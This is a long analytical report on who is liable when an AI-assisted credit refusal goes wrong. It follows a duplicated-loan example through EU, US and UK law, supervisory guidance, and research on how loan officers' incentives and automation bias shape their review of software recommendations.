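The applicant with the duplicated loan may lose her appeal, or win it too late. Suppose she needs the car now and borrows the €10,000 elsewhere for four years. The second lender sees the same duplicated debt and charges her 11 percent, while the first would have charged 6 percent. The mistake costs her about €1,130 in extra interest. Whether anyone has to repay her depends on who caused the refusal, which country's law applies and what she can prove.

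### One refusal with three causes

Suppose also that the lender bought its model from a software vendor, and that an officer confirmed the refusal. The software added the credit bureau's two entries for the €5,000 loan and showed the officer only a total debt of €10,000, so she could not see that the two entries were identical. She confirmed the red result without opening the applicant's bank statement, which showed repayments on a single loan.

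The bureau, the vendor or the lender could each have prevented the refusal. The applicant would have qualified if the bureau's record had been correct. The duplicate debt would have been visible if the vendor's screen had listed the debts separately, or if the lender had checked the bank statement. Each firm can therefore blame the others. The bureau can argue that the lender should have checked the record, the vendor can argue that its software calculated correctly from the data it received, and the lender can argue that it was entitled to rely on a professional record.

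### Compensation under the GDPR

In the EU, the applicant's best claim is under data protection law. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of the regulation. They can claim it from the "controller", the firm that decides why and how to process their personal data. The applicant has to prove the breach, the harm and the link between them. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice held that a breach alone is not enough, but that the harm does not have to be serious. If the applicant proves all three, the firm must pay unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

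The bureau is the controller of its records and must keep them accurate, and the lender is the controller of the file its officer read, so the applicant can claim against both. If they took part in the same processing, each is liable for the applicant's full loss and can recover a share from the other. But the bureau could argue that keeping a record and deciding on a loan are separate operations, and the applicant might then have to show how much of the loss each firm caused.

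The vendor is usually not liable for a wrong decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that a firm that only supplies an AI system has no influence over the data its customer processes, so it does not become a joint controller unless a contract makes it one. A vendor that runs the software on its own servers for the lender has some narrower duties of its own.

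Damages can be small. In January 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let stand an award of €500 to a customer whose phone company had wrongly reported a disputed debt to the Schufa, a credit bureau. The phone company had to pay, so whoever supplies the bureau's data may also be liable, as a fourth party.

### Provider and deployer

When the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027, the vendor, as provider, will have to design the model for human oversight, and the lender, as deployer, will have to assign people to carry it out. A lender will have both sets of duties if it builds its own model, puts its own name on a vendor's model, or substantially changes one.

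Laux and Ruschemeier compared this division with psychological research on what causes automation bias. The provider controls some of the causes, such as the screen design and the instructions, while the lender controls others, including workload, training and whether staff have to answer for their decisions. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duty to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier think the lender's duty to provide competent and supported staff plausibly covers the causes the lender controls, but the Act does not say so explicitly.

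Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a vendor would not meet its duty just by warning in its manual that officers tend to trust the software too much, though they expect providers to try this. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so on their reading the vendor in the example would also have to ask whether its warning worked. Only the vendor can redesign the screen to list the debts separately, which would probably do more good than any warning, but it would need the lender to give officers more than six minutes per file.

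They also point out that providers can decide for themselves whether a system is exempt because it merely supports a human assessment. That gap should matter little for consumer lending, since the Act doesn't allow the exemption for any system that profiles people, as credit scoring does.

None of these duties gives the applicant a right to compensation, but she can complain to the responsible authority, which can investigate and fine the vendor or the lender. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA judgment, a refusal can still count as solely automated under data protection law even if both firms have complied fully with the AI Act and the officer had real power to decide.

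### Proving automation bias

An authority that accused a lender of tolerating automation bias would have to show that the bias occurred. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, one decision is rarely enough, because psychologists establish a bias from many decisions, usually in experiments. Re-enacting a lender's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including the information officers received and the time stamps on their decisions. A log showing that an officer confirmed 40 refusals in an hour and never opened an attachment would be better evidence than a single wrong refusal.

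The authority also has to know what the right decision would have been, which is harder when the dispute is about fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats a selection rate below 80 percent of another group's as a warning sign. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 percent, which triggers the warning. A reviewer may still reasonably think the process was fair, since inviting one more woman would have removed the difference.

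Whether the loan was duplicated has a clear answer, because the applicant had either one loan or two. If the officer had instead missed the importance of a future pension, experts could disagree about whether the officer should have approved the application. For a GDPR claim, the applicant needs to prove that the record was wrong, that this breached a duty and that it cost her money, but she does not have to prove automation bias.

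### Two directives that won't help her

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm involving AI. The directive would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a firm had breached a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

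Our applicant may have lost little, because the proposal's preamble left out cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person made the decision. The lender and the vendor could have argued that the directive did not cover the refusal because an officer had confirmed it. If that argument had succeeded, a token review would have protected them from the kind of claim the directive was supposed to make easier.

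The new Product Liability Directive became law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. But it compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The applicant's €1,130 loss is purely financial, so she cannot recover it from the vendor under this directive. She also cannot use the directive against the bureau, because the directive does not treat information, such as an entry in a credit file, as a product.

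National law may fill part of the gap. In Germany, anyone who spreads a false statement of fact that endangers another person's credit can be liable for the resulting loss. That could help the applicant against the bureau, but not against a vendor whose software calculated correctly from the wrong figures.

### The bureau's duties in the United States

An American applicant would also turn first to the credit bureau. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bureau to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. A bureau that follows reasonable procedures is not liable just because an entry is wrong. If it was careless, it must compensate the applicant for her actual loss. If it broke the law wilfully, a court can award her $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss, and can add punitive damages.

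In 2011 a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because TransUnion's credit report on him carried an alert that his name might match one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that only 1,853 of them could sue in federal court over TransUnion's careless procedures. The court found no concrete harm to the others because TransUnion had not sent their reports to any business.

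The applicant with the duplicated loan would pass that test, since the bureau sent her report to a lender that then refused her. If the error came from the bank that reported the loan, she could generally sue that bank only if she had first disputed the entry through the bureau and the investigation that followed was inadequate.

The lender may have broken no federal law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination and requires lenders to give specific reasons, but it does not require every decision to be correct. If the lender named the bureau and accurately gave "existing debt" as the reason, she would probably have no claim against it under either statute, even though its officer ignored the bank statement. A vendor that only supplied the software would normally be even harder to hold liable.

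American and European law also describe the bureau's role in opposite ways. An American lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must tell them that the bureau did not make the decision. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a European bureau may have made the decision if the lender drew strongly on its score.

### The same rent record, different rights

In the United States, an applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got a record, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. The article covers a warning from Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who was concerned that rent and employment records could act as proxies for characteristics, such as race, that lenders are not allowed to consider.

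Suppose a lender refuses someone because a record wrongly shows that she paid her rent late. The table sets out her main federal rights.

| Source of the rent record | What the lender must tell her | How she can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A credit bureau or tenant-screening company | The company's name and her right to a free copy | She disputes the entry, and the company must investigate |
| Her landlord, who told the lender directly | That she can ask, within 60 days, what kind of information it used | No right to an investigation under credit-reporting law |
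| Payments from her account at the same bank | Only the specific reasons for the refusal | She has to persuade the bank |

The lender must also give specific reasons in the first two cases. She has a right to an investigation in only one of the three, even though the false statement and its effect on her application are the same in each. In the EU, her rights to see and correct her data apply to every data controller, so they depend much less on how the record reached the lender.

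### Discrimination without intent

If the model treated a whole group of people unfairly, the lender's liability would depend partly on its intentions, but a claim under the doctrine of disparate impact does not require proof of intent. Under that doctrine, a lender can be liable for a neutral rule that harms a protected group much more than others, unless it can justify the rule. For example, the vendor's model might give great weight to how long people had lived at their address, and so reject many more Black applicants than white applicants with the same repayment prospects.

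An amendment to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 removed disparate-impact claims for ordinary consumer credit. The CFPB now takes the view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise them. A lender that deliberately uses rent records as a proxy for race still breaks the law, but the CFPB is now much less likely to act if a model the lender bought has learned the same proxy from the data without the lender's knowledge.

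Courts may disagree with the CFPB, since American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute since 2024. Mortgage applicants can also rely on the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which it had accused of using an AI underwriting model that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Barr's warning therefore still matters, but it comes from one governor and does not create a new claim.

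### American guidance on models

Bank supervisors can act even when no applicant sues. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 version of the main American guidance on how banks should manage the risk of faulty models. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks and summarises the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, discusses how to test models, monitor their results and check products from vendors. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models.

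The guidance covers statistical models, so it would apply to the vendor's model in the example. It excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it.

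American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many questions about AI themselves. By contrast, the president of the American Bankers Association called the updates necessary and practical, and noted that supervisors often assess banks' use of AI under this framework (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework that partly fills the gap. It is titled "Super Intelligence" because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with that phrase. According to the OCC (2026), the framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, while the April principles continue to apply to other models. A bank may therefore have to consult both documents if its officer sees a statistical default estimate next to a language model's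 summary.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the framework's two kinds of human control. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A "human on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Examiners can consider how serious and reversible a decision is when judging how much human control it needs. But the framework is a resource for examiners and sets no expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

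### Better Markets' criticism

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, considers the OCC's AI guidance for banks too weak. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the guidance does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also faults the OCC for omitting the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks, and for being inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

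The first complaint needs some qualification. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework acknowledges that complex systems can make an outcome harder to explain, and it leaves banks' existing legal obligations unchanged. Those obligations include giving specific reasons for refusing credit. Better Markets is right that the framework adds nothing to them.

The second complaint is also partly right. The framework mentions boards and accountable executives only as something a bank "may" put in place, which is weaker than stating that the board is responsible for the model regardless of what arrangements the bank has made. The charge of inconsistency also has some support. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk and does not require banks to define how much AI risk they will accept, but the governance section suggests that a board may define this limit.

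It is uncertain how hard examiners will press a bank on any of this. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list a final rule from August on unsafe practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make such criticism harder. The senator is worried about threats that AI makes worse, including cyberattacks, but these policies could also protect a bank with poor human review of loans. The OCC's revised guidance on vendors and other third parties was still a proposal in November.

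### Senior managers in Britain

British regulators can hold an individual manager responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covers banks and most other financial firms, senior managers have documented areas of responsibility. A regulator can fine or ban a manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule in that person's area and that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

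Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, argue that holding managers personally responsible is the best answer to opaque AI because it removes the excuse that nobody understood the model. A manager who bought a model she could not explain would have to show what she did about it, for example how she tested it and what she asked the vendor. Buckley and colleagues would also require firms to investigate AI systems before using them, make them explainable and set up committees to review them.

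The case of Carlos Abarca shows that using a vendor does not protect a manager. Abarca was chief information officer of the British bank TSB in 2018, when its move to a new computer system built and run by a supplier locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined him £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed that supplier properly.

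A single refusal caused by a duplicated loan would almost certainly not lead to such a fine. The regulator would need to find a breach by the firm, such as a review process that regularly missed incorrect records. Any fine would go to the state, so the applicant would still have to seek compensation elsewhere.

She might have a claim against whoever supplied the wrong record, as Richard Durkin did. Durkin signed a credit agreement for a laptop in 1998 and returned the computer the next day. The lender, HFC Bank, rejected his argument that the agreement was over and told credit bureaus he had defaulted. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the bank should have looked into his argument before reporting him, and restored an award of £8,000 for the damage to his credit. He did not recover the much larger sum he said he had lost because he could not buy a house in Spain.

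### When the officer herself is liable

The officer who confirmed the refusal would rarely have to compensate the applicant. In the EU, the GDPR claim is against her employer, because an employee who handles data as part of her job is not a controller. She becomes one if she uses the data for her own purposes, such as looking up a neighbour. The AI Act likewise places duties on the provider and the deployer, but none on the individual reviewer.

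Her employer could try to recover its losses from her, but employment law may limit this. In Germany, an employee who was only slightly careless owes her employer nothing. If she was moderately careless, they share the loss. She usually bears all or most of it only if she was grossly careless or acted on purpose. A court would probably not find her grossly careless for missing a duplicate that the vendor's screen concealed, especially when she had under six minutes for the file.

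American officers face more personal risk when they discriminate. A loan officer who refuses a mortgage because of the applicant's race can be liable under the Fair Housing Act, and her employer is normally liable too. For other credit, Regulation B defines a creditor as a person who regularly takes part in credit decisions. An applicant could argue that this definition includes the officer, though the bank has more money and is the more obvious defendant. Bank regulators can also fine or ban individual employees for breaking the law or for unsafe practices, but an honest mistake on one file would not be nearly enough.

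In Britain, conduct rules for nearly all staff at financial firms require an officer to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. The regulator can take action against her personally if she breaks them. An officer who signs hundreds of refusals without opening the files could in principle be in breach, although the regulator would have good reason to look first at the manager who set her workload.

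When an officer carelessly confirms a wrong decision, legal liability falls mostly on her employer. She may still lose her bonus or her job, which could influence her decisions more than the remote risk of being sued.

### Does the lender answer for everything anyway?

Some lawyers and regulators would say that responsibility is less divided than all this suggests. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises British financial firms that regulatory accountability ultimately lies with them. Vendors may accept responsibility for their algorithms but not for every result the system produces with a customer's data. The firm that deals with the customer must therefore have a way to handle her complaint, whoever caused the loss. In a talk recorded in the NCRC's *Michael Barr* (2026), Barr made a similar point about fair-lending law: "It shouldn't matter whether you're a Fintech or a bank". On this view,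 the applicant and the regulator both know to approach the lender, which can settle any remaining questions with its suppliers.

This describes supervision well. A lender cannot avoid responsibility to its regulator by blaming the model's vendor, and the Abarca case shows that its managers can't either. But the description fits compensation poorly, as the possible legal actions over one duplicated loan show.

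| Who acts | Against whom | What they must prove | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant in the EU | Bureau, lender or both | A GDPR breach that caused her harm | A correction and compensation |
| EU data protection authority | Bureau or lender | A GDPR breach | Orders, and fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| EU AI Act authority, from December 2027 | Vendor or lender | Poor design, or unsuitable or unsupported staff | Orders, and fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
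| Applicant in the US | Bureau | A false entry, careless procedures and harm | Her actual loss, or more if the breach was wilful |
| Applicant in the US | Lender | Discrimination, or missing or inaccurate reasons | Her actual loss and up to $10,000 in punitive damages |
| British financial regulator | Senior manager | A breach by the firm, and no reasonable steps to prevent it | A fine or a ban |
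| Lender | Vendor | A breach of their contract | Whatever the contract allows |

The two American claims are the clearest case against the opposing view. The applicant can sue the bureau over the false entry. She probably cannot sue the lender for relying on it, even though the lender made the decision and its officer had the bank statement. A supervisor might criticise the lender for poor review, but that would not compensate her.

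The lender is unlikely to make the last claim. The flawed refusal cost it perhaps €600 in lost profit, too little to justify a dispute with its vendor. Many such refusals might justify one, but the lender would first have to find them.

Pinsent Masons mentions a British law on self-driving vehicles under which the insurer is liable for damage that an insured vehicle causes. The insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was at fault. A similar rule for credit would let a wrongly refused applicant recover her loss from the lender, which could then claim against the bureau and the vendor. She would need to prove only that the refusal was flawed and how much money she lost because of it. The GDPR comes close to this when two controllers take part in the same processing, but it does not include the vendor. The main objection is that lenders would pay for errors they could not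 have detected and would probably pass the cost on to borrowers.

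## How liability and incentives change officers' and lenders' behaviour

The officer who confirmed the refusal over the duplicated loan will almost never have to compensate the applicant. But if she approves someone who then defaults, she may lose a bonus or a promotion. Her incentives can differ greatly from her employer's, and this affects how she treats a recommendation she disagrees with.

### The officer's choice

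Suppose the software recommends refusing a loan and the officer is considering an override. If she approves the loan and the borrower repays, she gains *g*, perhaps part of a bonus or recognition from her manager. If the borrower defaults, she is blamed and loses *b*. If she follows the recommendation, she gains nothing and nobody blames her. If the chance of repayment is *p*, an override is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*b* to her on average, so she benefits from overriding only when *p* is above *b*/(*b* + *g*).

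The same formula works for the lender, with profit and loss in place of credit and blame.

| Who decides | Gain if the borrower repays | Loss if the borrower defaults | Approves above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Officer who fears blame | 1 | 19 | 95% |
| Officer rewarded for volume | 1 | 1 | 50% |

An applicant with a 90 percent chance of repaying is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 to this lender, but the officer who fears blame rejects her. An applicant with a 60 percent chance costs the lender 10 on average, but the officer rewarded for volume approves him. In this formula, whether an officer defers to the software or lends recklessly depends only on the ratio of blame to reward.

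An officer may read the payslip, conclude that the software is wrong, and still refuse the loan because she fears the personal risk of an override. This is not automation bias, so training her to be more sceptical of the software would not change her decision.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a more general version of this idea. Its decision-maker shares her employer's aims but suffers an extra loss when she goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. With the lender's figures of 10 and 40, an extra loss of 150 for a default after an override raises the chance of repayment she requires from 80 to 95 percent when the software recommends refusal. It stays at 80 percent when the software recommends approval. She would therefore lend to someone with a 90 percent chance of repaying if the software recommended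 approval, and refuse someone with the same chance if it recommended refusal.

One proposed remedy is for the software to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that the officer has nothing to deviate from. The yellow light at German banks comes close to this, but it doesn't help an unusual applicant who gets a clear red.

### When following the software is not safe

The formula assumes that the officer knows the chance of repayment, cares only about *g* and *b*, and can review a file without effort. It also assumes that nobody blames her for following the software. If nobody blames her for following it on approvals either, she has no reason to stop a green application, however doubtful it looks.

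A lender could remove this protection by blaming the officer for every default, whatever the software recommended. She would then apply her 95 percent threshold to green files too and refuse customers the model had rightly approved.

The lender could also blame the officer for wrong refusals. If it discovers a share *q* of them and the blame for each is *r*, her threshold falls to *b*/(*b* + *g* + *qr*). To lower the fearful officer's threshold from 95 to 80 percent, *qr* must be 3.75. At the invented lender, appeals reveal about 5 of 300 flawed refusals, or one in 60, so the blame for each would have to be 225, nearly twelve times the blame for a default. If the lender found one in five, roughly the same blame as for a default would be enough, so finding more wrong refusals is more practical than punishing the few it finds now more heavily. The calculation is approximate, because a lender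 can discover that a refusal was flawed but never that the applicant would have repaid.

### The cost of effort

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effort of reviewing a file can by itself make a rational person defer too much to software. Suppose an officer would be right 80 percent of the time if she studied the file, and the software is right 75 percent of the time. She will still accept the software's answer if she values avoiding that effort at more than 5 percent of the difference between the reward for a right decision and the penalty for a wrong one.

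Holstein and colleagues tried paying people for thinking in an experiment with 180 participants, who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted images. Participants could accept an AI system's label or choose their own. The three groups in the experiment had the same maximum pay.

| Bonus for solving an image correctly oneself | Accepted the AI's label outright | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 64.3% |
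| On every image | 13% | 63.2% |
| Only when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% |

The bonus on every image nearly eliminated open reliance on the AI and slightly reduced accuracy. Many participants chose to solve an image themselves but then entered the AI's suggested label. Some may have agreed with it, but others wrote that they did this to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus worked better, especially on images that people usually label better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50 to 57 percent.

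Labelling images is very unlike judging loans, and the overall differences in accuracy were small. Still, a lender that paid officers for each "independent assessment" could easily get the same result, with reviews recorded as independent that mostly repeat the software's answer. A bonus limited to files where the software is unsure would also give officers no reward for finding flawed refusals among the files it clearly marks red.

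### Three ways to pay a loan officer

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) reports the best test of how pay affects lending decisions, an experiment with about 200 loan officers from Indian banks. The officers judged batches of six real past applications for small-business loans. Each batch contained four loans that had performed well, one that had gone bad, and one application that the original lender had turned down, but the officers did not know this mix.

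The researchers randomly varied what an officer earned for each decision. Her pay depended on whether she approved the loan and, under two of the three schemes, on whether the borrower had kept up the payments. The table also shows the threshold at which an officer who cared only about her pay should have approved the loan.

| Scheme | Rupees if the loan performs / defaults / she refuses | Threshold | Approved, all files | Approved, good loans | Refused, bad loans |
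|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 / 0 / 10 | 50% | 72% | 78% | 28% |
| Penalty for default | 50 / −100 / 0 | 67% | 69% | 75% | 39% |
| Volume | 20 / 20 / 0 | 0% | 84% | 87% | 19% |

The order matches the formula's prediction. The penalty made officers better at catching bad loans, and Cole and colleagues found no clear fall in approvals of good ones after controlling for other factors. Punishing defaults need not make officers timid if the reward for a good loan is large enough. Here the penalty was twice the reward, but the fearful officer in the earlier example faced blame 19 times as large as her gain.

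The size of the effects matches the financial incentives less well. Officers paid for volume had no financial reason to refuse anyone, yet they refused about one file in six. Cole and colleagues think officers also cared about their careers and reputations. Younger officers and those from private banks, who probably had more to gain from impressing an employer, read more of each file whatever the pay scheme.

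Delaying officers' pay weakened the incentives. In some sessions officers had to pay for parts of the file, and those facing the penalty bought more than those on the baseline scheme. The extra effort disappeared when the pay came three months later. Real defaults often take longer than that to appear, so a bonus tied to them may motivate officers less than a bank hopes. Giving officers 200 rupees at the start that they could then lose also made little difference.

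Volume pay was the best of the three schemes for creditworthy applicants but the worst for catching borrowers who would default, some of whom would presumably have been better off without the loan. The officers had no software recommendation to follow or override, so the experiment supports the part of the formula about reward and penalty but does not test deference to software.

### Getting a refusal past the software

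Paying officers by loan volume has similar effects in real branches. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a bank that moved some officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. Those officers' origination rates rose by 31 percent, their loan sizes by 15 percent and their default rates by 28 percent.

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) found that letting the software decide did not prevent this at a large European bank. The study examined 242,011 consumer loan applications from between May 2008 and June 2010. Officers could not override an automatic rejection, but they could change the data and ask for a new score. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on defaults. With no blame for a default, the formula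 gives a threshold of zero.

In one case, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The software gave it a rating of 12, one step too low to pass. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, but the application failed, so the officer put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

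Such cases were part of a general pattern. When the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, it left the officers' targets unchanged. Applications first rated 12, which would previously have passed, now went through the software 0.83 more times on average. Among loans approved right at the new cut-off, 10.1 percent of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8 percent of the rest, a difference that honest corrections should not produce. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the published version of the study, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

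These officers resisted the software even though they had no formal power to override it. Removing their discretion over the decision shifted the problem to the data.

This makes it harder to correct flawed refusals. Berg and colleagues found that default rates were higher when officers had reduced a customer's recorded debts or costs, and when they had made their changes quickly. An honest officer who removes the duplicated loan also reduces a recorded debt, from €10,000 to €5,000, and turns a refusal into an approval within a minute or two. Her entry in the change log looks the same as that of an officer who invented a figure. Barring officers from changing data would stop both, so a bank would do better to allow the correction and require the officer to attach the bank statement.

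### One button or six

Blame and reward may matter less to an officer who does not feel that the decision is hers. In a study outside lending, *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how having fewer options affects people's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and software left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants could also reject every action. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

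Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, and felt that they had less influence on it and knew less about the situation. These feelings did not differ detectably among participants with two, four or six actions. Participants with one action made the best decisions, because the software never removed the right action in the first nine emergencies.

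The participants with one action were in much the same position as German front-desk staff with a red result. If the finding also applies to those staff, they will not feel responsible for a flawed refusal. But Faas and colleagues measured feelings after a simulation with no real consequences. They did not test whether people who feel less responsible take less care, and their participants seem to have stayed attentive throughout.

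Because there was no difference between offering two actions and six, a lender could be tempted to add a second button that has no effect. An officer who can "confirm" or "refer" may feel responsible for her choice even if nobody acts on the referrals. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. Their participants had one, the option to reject every action, and used it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

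### Moral crumple zones

A person can feel little responsibility for an outcome and still take the blame for it. The researcher M.C. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system absorbs blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

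One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that the automation also contributed, partly by leaving pilots with little practice flying by hand.

A loan officer who has six minutes for a file and a screen that hides a duplicate record can become a "crumple zone", the person blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. Her name is on the refusal, and her manager can say that a trained person checked it. But flawed refusals seldom come to light, so she is more likely to be blamed for approving a loan that defaults. That would affect her bonus, appraisal or job rather than land her in court.

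If a loan officer expects to be blamed for any bad outcome, neither following the software nor overriding it protects her. Reading the application carefully might, but she doesn't have time, so she may protect herself with paperwork instead.

None of these experiments tested whether dividing liability among the bureau, the vendor and the lender makes officers careless. Cole and colleagues varied pay, and Faas and colleagues varied the number of available actions, but neither varied who was legally liable for a mistake. Any claim about how divided liability affects officers is therefore an inference from studies of other pressures.

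### How lenders and vendors respond

Firms also adapt to liability. There is evidence that something like each of the four responses below happens, but the claim that liability motivates them is based mostly on argument.

| Response | Documented | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal reviewers | Some firms have human reviewers who change little or nothing | Lenders add them to escape the rules on automated decisions |
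| Contracts that limit a vendor's liability | Lawyers report that vendors do not accept responsibility for every result | The limits make vendors less careful |
| Defensive record-keeping | Loan officers leave out bad news that reflects on them | Lenders write files mainly to satisfy regulators |
| Full automation | Some lenders decide small loans without people | They do so because human review creates legal risk |

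An officer who clicks "confirm" on 3,000 refusals a month, at ten seconds each, spends just over eight hours on them, so a lender that got away with such nominal review would escape Article 22 of the GDPR at little cost. Uber's largely symbolic reviewers and the bank staff who only explained decisions are examples of nominal review, but neither case shows that the firm added people to avoid the law. Britain may provide a rough test, because its lenders have had less to gain from claiming human involvement since February 2026. If many of them now drop their reviewers, avoiding the law was probably part of the reason for having them.

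**Vendor contracts.** Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, commonly at about a year's fees. The invented lender's 300 flawed refusals cost it about €81,000 a month, or nearly €1 million a year, because 285 of the borrowers would have earned it €600 each and 15 would have lost it €6,000 each. If the vendor's annual fee and the cap were both €200,000, the vendor would bear at most about a fifth of the loss, even if every flawed refusal was its fault. It would have little financial reason to redesign a screen that hides duplicate debts, unless it feared losing the customer.

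Global Finance's *AI and Lenders* reports that some lenders also protect themselves by requiring vendors to provide a record of exactly what the AI read and regular tests for discriminatory results. The article's source for this appears to be Omar Abassi, the founder of a lending software company, so it is not neutral evidence of how common the practice is. The record would help the applicant with the duplicated loan if someone checked it.

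The firmest evidence concerns officers and comes from *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), which used a commercial bank's internal reports to show that loan officers withheld bad news about borrowers if it reflected poorly on their own ability. When officers expected a colleague to take over a borrower, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Admitting a problem did less harm to an officer's career than having a successor expose it. An officer who realises she has confirmed a flawed refusal has a similar reason to keep quiet, and she might be more open if she knew a colleague would handle any appeal.

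Cole and colleagues also say that paying officers by volume led them to rate loans as less risky, possibly because they did not want to approve loans they had rated badly. But the effect disappeared when they compared ratings by the same officers and of the same loans, so the finding only weakly supports the idea.

A lender's records can also omit changes that an officer made to an application. At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, the official systems kept only the last version of each application. An auditor would have found debts of €10,000 and a passing score, with no sign that the officer had first entered €23,000. Only one risk-management system kept the earlier versions, and officers generally did not know about it. Nothing suggests that the bank did this to protect itself, but a lender worried about lawsuits would have a reason to do the same.

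An American lender could conclude that full automation is safer, because human review can create evidence against the lender. If an officer had a bank statement that revealed a duplicate entry and ignored it, the applicant's lawyer can argue that the lender should have known about the duplicate. That argument is harder to make if no person opened the file. Officers can also expose their employer to discrimination claims.

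Lenders also have other good reasons to automate. Jansen and colleagues list savings in time and labour, greater accuracy and fewer conflicts of interest, and do not mention legal risk. At the car lender they studied, the machine's profit advantage was 2.7 percentage points overall and about 7.5 just below the loan-to-value threshold, where the underwriters' conflict of interest was greatest. That gap would justify automation even if nobody sued. In the EU, removing the officer also makes the refusal subject to Article 22 of the GDPR, so a lender worried about liability has a reason to keep a person in the process, though not necessarily to give that person time to review the case.

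## How to test whether a lender's human review works

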